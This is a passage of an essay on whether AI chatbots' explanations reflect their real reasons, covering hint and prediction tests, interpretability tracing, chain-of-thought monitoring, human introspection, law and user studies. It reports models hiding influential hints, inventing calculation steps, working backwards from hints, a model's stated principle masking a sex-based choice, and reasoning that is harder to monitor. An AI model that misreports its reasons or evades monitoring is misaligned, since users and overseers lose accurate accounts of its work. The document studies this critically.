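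A changed answer is harder to interpret, because disrupting the format of the reasoning can change what a model does even if the content didn't matter. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns of this problem and corrects for it by comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text. After the correction, the model it studied still depended on the content of its reasoning, but only modestly, and much less than the raw number of changed answers suggested.

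### Testing the headache reply

Both procedures apply directly to the invented headache case, in which the user writes "It's probably stress" and the chatbot blames tension, citing normal vision and the lack of fever. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a researcher would send each version of the message many times. The counts below are invented as well:

| Version of the message | Replies that blame tension |
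|---|---|
| Complete | 28 of 30 |
| Without "It's probably stress" | 3 of 30 |
| Without "no fever" | 28 of 30 |
| Without "my vision is fine" | 27 of 30 |
| Without either sign | 27 of 30 |
| With "a fever of 39°C" in place of "no fever" | 1 of 30 |

The user's remark works like a planted hint. Without it, the AI almost never diagnoses tension, so the remark had a large influence on the diagnosis, but the AI's explanation omits it.

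Removing the two signs, singly or together, changes almost nothing. The test without both signs is needed because either one might have been enough by itself. If so, removing only one would have had no effect even though the pair mattered, and a researcher who only removed them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the explanation was false.

The last row complicates the verdict on the fever. Mentioning that there was no fever made no difference, presumably because the chatbot assumes there is none unless the user reports one. But a fever would have changed the answer. The lack of fever was therefore relevant under Barez and colleagues' rule, but not under a test that only deletes the sentence. Both results are correct, because whether the stated reason is false depends on what it is compared with. On either comparison, the reply cites a condition that the diagnosis needed but leaves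 out the remark that produced it, and that omission is what the user most needs to know about.

### Predicting the next answer

Someone who knows a model's real reasons should be able to tell what it will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* builds its test on this idea. In its example, a model assesses heart disease in two patients who differ only in age, and gives different answers. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age and so help an observer predict the second.

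Each of five observer models saw a question, the first model's answer to it, and a second question in which one or two details were different. It then predicted the second answer with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the explanation scores a third. A perfect explanation would score 1, a useless one 0, and a misleading one less than 0.

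The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models in the study, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It was much higher for questions about diabetes (43%) than for moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the shortfall arises because models can answer the same question differently each time, which makes perfect prediction impossible. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency limited the possible gain to about 78%, and its explanations achieved 36%.

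Averages like these include some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. One came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was clear and the principle respectable, but the model apparently chose based on the victims' sex, sparing the women both times.

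Unlike the hint test, this test doesn't require researchers to know in advance which factor to look for. It also ties faithfulness to something laypeople often want from an explanation, which is to know what would have changed the advice. But it tests only what the model does, so an explanation can lead to correct predictions of every answer and still misdescribe how the model reached them.

### Comparing the explanation with the calculation

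*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), for example, traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation correctly shows why the answer is 95, but only the sum of the last digits matches what the model did. The tracing found that the model used an estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but developed its own methods for adding in a separate learning process.

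If a model says it added two numbers by carrying the 1 but used another method, a prediction test would not reveal the difference. Carrying the 1 always gives the right total, so an observer who believed the explanation would predict all of the model's correct answers. Whether the explanation counts as faithful depends on what the listener wants to know. A patient usually wants to know which facts mattered, but an engineer who needs to know when the method will fail has to know how the calculation ran.

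The researchers build a more readable copy of part of the model, in which many components correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". They trace the connections between these components to form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, then test it by suppressing a concept in the real model. In one medical case, a pregnant woman had high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The researchers found components for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never named. When they suppressed these components, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

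They also traced a case closer to the invented one. A woman had a sudden headache, much worse than her usual ones, and the model could ask one question. It asked about neck stiffness and explained that this could indicate bleeding around the brain. Inside the model, the details of the headache had activated components for this kind of bleeding, and those components pushed the model towards "neck", so the stated reason was one of the real reasons for the question.

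Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this research, adds examples from written working. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote down an intermediate step, the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the model too. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer. The invented steps look like the real ones, so a reader can't tell them apart.

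The method has severe limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they could explain only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they published are their successes. In 2025, a person needed several hours to follow the model's calculation for a prompt of a few dozen words, and chains of thought can run to thousands of words.

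In a later study, Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools that read another model's internal activity, and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were when it only read the conversation. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something. Information hidden this way stands out inside a model in a way that ordinary causes of behaviour don't seem to.

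### When the written working does real work

A chain of thought can still be part of how a model gets its answer. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the later steps have to use the earlier ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into written reasoning carry through, and reports that how much the reasoning affects what comes after it depends partly on the difficulty of the task.

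A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites, found that models often go on generating reasoning long after their answer is settled. This is a problem for laypeople because many of their questions are easy for a model. A chatbot hardly needs written reasoning to link a dull headache with tension, so the answer may depend on that reasoning much less than it would in a long piece of mathematics.

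Even incomplete reasoning can be useful for monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025) argue, in Young's summary, that the reasoning doesn't have to reflect the whole calculation, as long as it differs often enough between good and bad behaviour. The reasoning behind the headache reply would meet this standard if it included "the user thinks it's stress, so I'll go with that", whatever else it left out.

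Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that this model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence comes largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that the very smallest models explain themselves less faithfully, but beyond a modest level of ability, it does not find that larger commercial models are more faithful than smaller ones.

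### Training models to report on themselves

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, developers could try to train them on what actually causes their behaviour instead, but this is hard to find out for enough cases. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their own experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its past conversations and a proposed change to the prompt, and trained it to say whether the change would alter its behaviour.

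This worked for both models they trained, including on planted hints, which the training hadn't covered. After training, each model was about as good at predicting its own behaviour as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversation. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the models had learned to observe their own workings. To test this, the researchers trained two small models on facts about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

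*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* seems to show the opposite. Models' explanations of their own answers helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Both results can be right, because the other models had not been trained on the behavior of the model they were explaining. A model's explanations may contain slightly more information about its behavior than those of an outsider without that training, but no more than those of an outsider with it. At most, self-knowledge explains a small part of why these explanations are useful.

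Training models to give explanations in their own words has been less successful. The larger of Karvonen and colleagues' models became better at recognising when a hint had changed its answer, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one didn't improve. For other kinds of behaviour, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Hase and Potts's training method also generalised poorly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions, so testing only with hints would have made the method look much better than it was.

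### What no present test can establish

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to compare its explanations with, so every test of faithfulness relies on a substitute, such as a planted hint or a correct prediction. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had not agreed on a measure. In the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

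The results are also rates across many replies, while a user has to judge a single one. Suppose a user's remark changes the answer in 30 of 100 conversations, and the model mentions the remark as a reason in 70% of those 30 and in none of the others. Of the 79 replies that don't mention the remark, 9 were still changed by it. When a reply doesn't mention the remark, the chance that the remark changed the answer is therefore about 11%, down from 30%. If the model mentions the remark in only 29% of the conversations where it changed the answer, close to Young's figure for final answers, the chance falls only to about 23%.

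None of these tests can show that an explanation is complete, either. Changing the prompt reveals only the influence of what the researcher thought to change. A model may also favour a diagnosis because of something in its training, which editing the user's message can't remove. The hardest cases are those where researchers can't make a clean comparison. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it detected signs of a test, though it wrote nothing about them. To find out, researchers would have to see how the model behaves when it detects no such signs, but they can't be sure they have removed them all.

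## Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

No test can yet show that an AI's explanation of its answer is complete. Nobody can show this of a doctor's explanation either, and patients rely on doctors every day. Some scholars therefore accuse critics of AI of applying a double standard. Their argument has three steps:

1. People's accounts of their own decisions are often unfaithful.
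2. It is still reasonable to rely on human experts.
3. A faithful explanation therefore can't be a condition for relying on a machine.

The third claim doesn't quite follow from the first two. If a garage gets paid only when the car runs, a driver can reasonably use it and ignore everything the mechanic says. But he can't conclude from this that explanations don't matter at a garage that gets paid either way. Similarly, something that machines lack may make up for experts' unfaithful explanations, and most of the debate is about what that could be.

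### What people know about their own decisions

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects the classic evidence for the first step. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked.

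The position of the stockings works much like a hint planted in a language model's prompt. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a description of such an experiment often guessed the reasons participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes it, without observing the cause in themselves.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but complain that no research programme had continued its work. Their own attempt to do so is *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. For three of the fifteen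 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly swap the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Most of the others explained a choice they had never made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest.

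The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that people can produce a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, and that a listener can't tell it from any other reason. It doesn't establish a more radical reading they mention, that invented reasons are the norm and true ones the exception, because a participant who was holding the right photograph may still have reported her reasons accurately. Choosing between strangers' faces is also an odd task with nothing at stake, although a later experiment with the taste of jam and the smell of tea had similar results. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

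Phillips and colleagues review this research in their NIST report and call people's explanations of their own judgements "largely unreliable". For example, people are wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone. The report also cites brain activity that precedes awareness of a decision by up to ten seconds, but this is weaker evidence, because a person could become aware of a decision late and still report its cause correctly. People are somewhat better at knowing how far to trust their own judgement. They often recognise their errors without feedback, and their confidence in a decision predicts whether it is right better than chance.

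### Experts at work

A cardiologist reading a scan has far more training and far more at stake than someone choosing between photographs, but her training may make her explanations worse. According to Phillips and colleagues, researchers think that experts' judgements become more automatic with experience, and therefore harder to put into words. Having to explain a judgement can also interfere with making it.

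*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from working life. It quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed loan applicant than an unshaven one. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to justify it. A review of research found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, although judges have long experience of setting such material aside.

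But much expert work leaves better evidence of its reasons. A doctor orders a blood test, then orders a scan because of the result. A mechanic measures a brake pad before recommending a new one. Each step depends on the one before, and the records show what the expert knew and when. An AI's written reasoning is also more likely to be faithful when the AI needs it to solve the problem. The experiments with stockings and photographs involved no such steps, so they are better evidence about hunches than about long investigations.

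The first step of the argument therefore holds for quick judgements, but how well it holds for a doctor's or mechanic's considered advice is still unknown. This evidence also can't show whether people or current AI models are less faithful. Noticing a swapped photograph and acknowledging a planted hint are different tasks, so the 13% can't be compared with the rates at which models disclose hints.

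### The case for one standard

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demanding that an AI system reveal its inner workings when nobody asks this of a judge. A committee of the UK House of Lords came close to making this demand in 2018, when it said that regulators must be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people in these professions can't meet such a standard.

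Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining how something behaves. The *physical stance* explains it by physics and chemistry, the *design stance* by how its parts work together, and the *intentional stance* by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we explain that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A full account of her brain cells would be useless to her friends. They think that judges and officials justify decisions with reasons of this kind, and that AI systems should give similar explanations.

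For an insurer's software, such an explanation could list which factors raised or lowered a driver's price, and by how much. It could also show what would have changed the result. In an example from Zerilli and colleagues, a driver learns that he would have got the lowest price if he had done no more than a tenth of his driving at night.

He can use this information without knowing anything about software, but only if it is true of the software. If driving less at night would not change the price, he will have changed his habits for nothing. Under this proposal, an explanation can leave out the software's inner workings, but it must still be faithful, in the sense that it correctly names the factors that made a difference. The proposal gives a good reason not to show a layperson a diagram of a neural network, but it does not justify accepting false reasons.

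Part of the double standard may come from people wrongly believing that they understand how humans decide. The science writer Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this belief makes people object more when an algorithm's reasoning is hidden than when a judge's or doctor's is. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth. But if people trust human judgment too much, that could justify a stricter standard for humans just as easily as a looser one for machines.

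### Tested accuracy instead of explanations

In medicine, defenders of opaque systems rely on testing. London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and underestimate actuarial methods, which calculate a prediction from data on past cases. If a system has outperformed clinicians in careful tests, a patient who insists on an explanation may be choosing the less accurate diagnosis.

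Medicine also has a long record of treatments that work for unknown reasons, and some treatments with good explanations have failed. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much of the breast as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. In a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those given high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than those in the control group.

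These examples concern explanations of why a treatment works, not why the doctor chose it. A doctor who says "I prescribed this because it did well in trials" may be giving their real reason even if they don't know how the drug works. The history of medicine gives patients a reason to prefer tested treatments over elegant theories, but they can't use it to judge whether the reasons a doctor or chatbot gives are the real ones.

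The same defenders can reply that if an adviser's accuracy is well established, its reasons no longer matter. That is true only if the system is used for exactly what the tests covered. In one case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die ranked those with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate. The prediction was correct for patients who received that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have sent high-risk asthmatic patients home.

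Defenders of opaque systems recommend stricter testing for each use, which would guard against this. But a single accuracy score wouldn't have revealed the problem, whereas a doctor who saw how the system treated asthma could have recognised it at once. Faithful explanations can help people find out that a test no longer applies.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* gives a more practical reply to the charge that preferring understandable systems is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have reason to take this into account. An accurate system does little good if doctors won't use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves and make doctors and AI more accurate together. But doctors can compare an explanation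 with their medical knowledge, so even if explanations help doctors, they may not help patients.

### People design machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they hold that transparency is worth having where it is easy to achieve. Algorithms are often easier to inspect than brains, so there is a default reason to expect more of algorithms. People also choose how to build an algorithm and can change it, which makes them more responsible for its decisions than for another adult's. Günther and Kasirzadeh add in a footnote that people may have a right to privacy that machines don't.

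Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor failed and indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed it down. An explanation in terms of beliefs would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing. That is accurate, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design let one faulty sensor force the nose down.

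Passengers would have gained little from this information before boarding, so the example supports a stricter standard for what manufacturers show to engineers and investigators. The comparison with brains also favours chatbots less than it may seem, because researchers can read every number in a model but can still trace only a small part of the calculation behind an answer. They can run repeated experiments on a model's behaviour much more easily than on a person's, and in this respect machines are clearly more open to examination.

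Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no reasons that could be put into ordinary words. An image classifier might recognise dogs by multiplying and dividing the colour values of certain pixels in a way that matches no concept people have a name for. They call such a system a *proper* black box. Saying that it "noticed four legs" would be a guess that the listener could not check. The problem is harder to spot in a chatbot because it can always generate a fluent reason, whether or not that reason matches anything in its calculation.

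### Reasons that bind the speaker

Another reply is that people who give a reason also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone with even less the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. This gives her a motive to treat experience as important from then on, so her stated reason may become true of her later decisions even if it had little to do with the first.

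Later research on choice blindness provides some evidence for this. When participants saw the same pair of faces again, they tended to choose the one they had originally rejected but then given reasons for choosing. In another experiment, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. The resulting change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had explained the false answer as if it were their own.

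Philosophers who make this reply usually have in mind a black box with a separate program that explains its decisions. The explanation can't affect the box, so it can't commit the box to anything. A modern chatbot is different, because it uses the conversation so far, including its own stated reasons, to calculate its next answer. Those reasons can therefore influence what it does later in that conversation, but not in a new conversation without access to the old one. GPT-5.2, for example, didn't keep to its stated principle in the dilemma about the car after the researchers swapped the victims.

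This gives human experts an advantage with people who deal with them repeatedly. An employee can plan around what his manager says she values, but a patient who wants to know whether today's diagnosis is sound gains much less, because a doctor's later consistency can't make the first explanation true. The commitment may even do harm, as it did in a small way for the participants who kept choosing a face they hadn't liked.

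### Familiar errors

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, it does not follow that they should meet the same standard, because some things are riskier to leave unexplained than others. Human thinking is opaque in ways that are stable and much the same from person to person, and people have lived with it for a very long time. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them with different data and different goals. Hill thinks the standard should depend on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden process is, so he thinks a stricter standard for AI is not a double standard. A new kind of human whose hidden thinking was equally unpredictable would have to meet it too.

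His examples range from a system that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions to one that finds new ways to discriminate and to hide it. The first is speculative, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Patients know that a tired doctor may rush or that a surgeon may favour surgery, and can allow for it. But few users would guess that a single phrase in a prompt could turn a comedy into something much darker, as happened with Gemma-3-27B.

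Not every AI error is so strange. A chatbot that agrees with the user's guess about stress is making a mistake that any patient could recognise in a timid doctor. Research on judges suggests that human professionals also have biases their clients don't know about. Still, Hill's reply seems to me the best of those considered here for current models, because developers replace them so often that users have little time to learn a model's weaknesses.

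### Questions and sanctions

People also expect experts to answer for their mistakes. A doctor can lose her licence and an official can lose his job, but an algorithm can't be punished in these ways. Zerilli and colleagues reply that sanctions exist because people have motives to behave badly. They argue that machines have no such motives and so don't need sanctions, which only bring people up to the level where machines already are.

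That is more plausible for a simple scoring program than for a chatbot. Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback, which can reward an explanation for pleasing readers even when it is false. This training can make a model less accurate even if the model doesn't fear punishment or want money. But the reply is right that punishing the machine is irrelevant. A court can hold the developer or the hospital responsible, much as a garage pays for its mechanic's mistakes. The protection depends on who is legally liable, which a user can't learn from the explanation.

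Doctors and chatbots are more evenly matched at answering questions. A chatbot will answer follow-up questions at any length, which few doctors have time for, but each answer may be another post-hoc explanation. A doctor's answers can be too, but they can be checked against the patient's chart and the account of a colleague who was in the room. Zerilli and colleagues concede that committees may enforce some transparency because members have to defend their views to each other. They add that juries are a kind of committee and remain vulnerable to prejudicial publicity.

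### The same mistake for everyone

A single model may advise millions of people, so one flaw can affect them all. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's ruling also affects a whole country. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, for people and machines alike. Independent reviewers would regularly check how well the person or system making high-stakes decisions performs, while a qualification or certificate might be enough for minor ones.

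Their reply addresses the size of the effect but not how the errors are related. Suppose 10,000 people have the same misleading symptoms, and each sees a different doctor. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the doctors err independently, about 1,000 patients will get a wrong diagnosis. If those patients each see a second, equally good doctor, about 900 will get the right one.

Now suppose they all consult one model, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it misread these symptoms every time. The expected number of wrong diagnoses is the same, but if the flaw is there, all 10,000 patients get the wrong answer, and asking the model again doesn't help. The contrast is smaller in practice, because real models are less consistent than this one and doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, since many doctors learned from the same textbooks.

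Repetition also has an advantage, because once someone discovers the flaw, the developer can correct it for everybody, which is much faster than retraining 10,000 doctors. The argument from scale therefore mainly supports more testing before release and closer monitoring afterwards. It supports more faithful explanations only so far as they help someone find the flaw.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have taken different sides in this debate. US credit law applies much the same demanding standard to people and machines. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

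A lender that uses a scoring system must choose the reasons it gives from the factors in that system and can't leave out a principal one. It must disclose a principal factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. A letter that mentioned only income would therefore break the rule if the postcode had been a principal reason, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

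The rule that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit is much easier to enforce against software than against people. An examiner can change the postcode on an application and run it again, but can't make a loan officer forget how the applicant was dressed. A 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. The circular is guidance and the bureau can withdraw it, but the duty itself comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

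EU data protection law treats machines differently from people. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer's finances weren't good enough. The court held that a person in this position is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

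Giving the customer a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommended. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, so a loan officer who decides without such a system owes no explanation under this rule.

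Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask an organisation to explain some decisions it made using certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, even if a person had the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person asking must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify how to test whether the explanation is faithful.

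People may be unable to make much use of Article 86 until the duties for high-risk systems apply. An amending law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk category.

None of these rules would normally help the user who has a headache. They apply when a lender, employer or other organisation makes a decision about someone. The chatbot only gives advice, and the user decides whether to see a doctor.

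## What experiments show about laypeople and AI explanations

The user with the headache has no legal right to an explanation, but the chatbot gives one anyway, and the user must then decide whether to see a doctor. Researchers study decisions like this by giving people problems they can't solve, along with an AI's answer and sometimes an explanation. Because the researchers know which answers are wrong, they can test whether the explanation helps people spot the wrong ones or just makes them agree with the AI more often.

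### Why trust ratings aren't enough

Many experiments ask people how much they trust an AI system, but a high rating is good only if the system deserves it. An explanation that increases trust will improve people's decisions if the system is nearly always right, but will lead them to accept more mistakes if it is wrong half the time. The trust ratings may be the same in both cases.

Counting how often people agree with the AI has a similar problem. Suppose half of a system's answers are right and people accept 70% of all its answers. They might be accepting 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, which would be useful, or 70% of each, which would mean they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. Dividing the share of right answers that people accept by the share of wrong answers they accept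 gives a likelihood ratio, like the one for convincing explanations. A ratio of 1 again means that acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is right.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, show that people can rate an AI's justifications about as highly for wrong answers as for right ones. They had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of an AI and rate how well each reply justified its answer. When the AI gave an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

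Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. Participants who also saw its written explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, while those who saw its estimated probability for each option got 47%. The two groups' average trust ratings were 4.45 and 4.00 out of 5, and the differences in trust between groups weren't statistically significant.

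In another of their experiments, 27 people answered visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding the explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made people more confident.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, people who gave the system higher trust ratings also followed its advice more often. Researchers have to look at the decisions themselves to find out whether people followed the advice when they should have.

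### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, approximates the situation of someone who has only an explanation to go on. The problems came from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct, when four were right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

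Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted answer was right |
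|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 53% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 56% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 59% |

No group did well. The best group was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting answers at random, since half of the answers were correct.

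One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4, compared with no explanation. They were therefore mostly persuasive but also slightly informative. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about as much and did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues claim more in their abstract than these figures show. They write that chains of thought and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full chain of thought accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing, and they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations. People who saw the summary, like those who saw the two-sided explanation, accepted more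 right answers and fewer wrong ones.

They also write that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by their own figures, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That may be true, but the explanations still didn't increase false trust compared with giving no explanation.

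The differences are also small for groups of this size. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the gap between accepting 54% and 47% of wrong answers is about seven judgements. The standard error of that gap is about seven points, and probably more, because each person made four of the judgements. The rise in acceptance of right answers, from 60% to 75% with the full chain of thought, is a little over twice its standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

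### Arguments for and against

There is still good reason to expect two-sided explanations to help. A model can usually produce an argument for an answer whether the answer is right or wrong. If it also has to argue against the answer, its objections should be better when the answer is wrong, because there is a real mistake to find. If its objections are equally good in both cases, people will become more suspicious of every answer, and the likelihood ratio won't improve.

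The results fit the hopeful version. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and acceptance of right answers by 6, compared with the one-sided explanation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A patient who wrongly doubts a harmless diagnosis may waste an afternoon at the doctor's, while one who wrongly accepts it may miss something serious. Two-sided explanations would be less appealing to someone who has to make hundreds of minor decisions a day.

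Palod and colleagues also asked participants how well they knew each problem. The problems participants said they couldn't solve are the best comparison for most questions a patient asks. On these problems, participants judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, and between 57% and 59% with each of the other kinds of explanation. The full chain of thought did slightly better than the two-sided explanation, but the numbers are too small to rank them. With the one-sided explanation, more than half of the answers participants accepted on these problems were wrong.

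### The most "helpful" account of how the AI got there

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer:

| Explanation | Rated helpful |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 56.5% |

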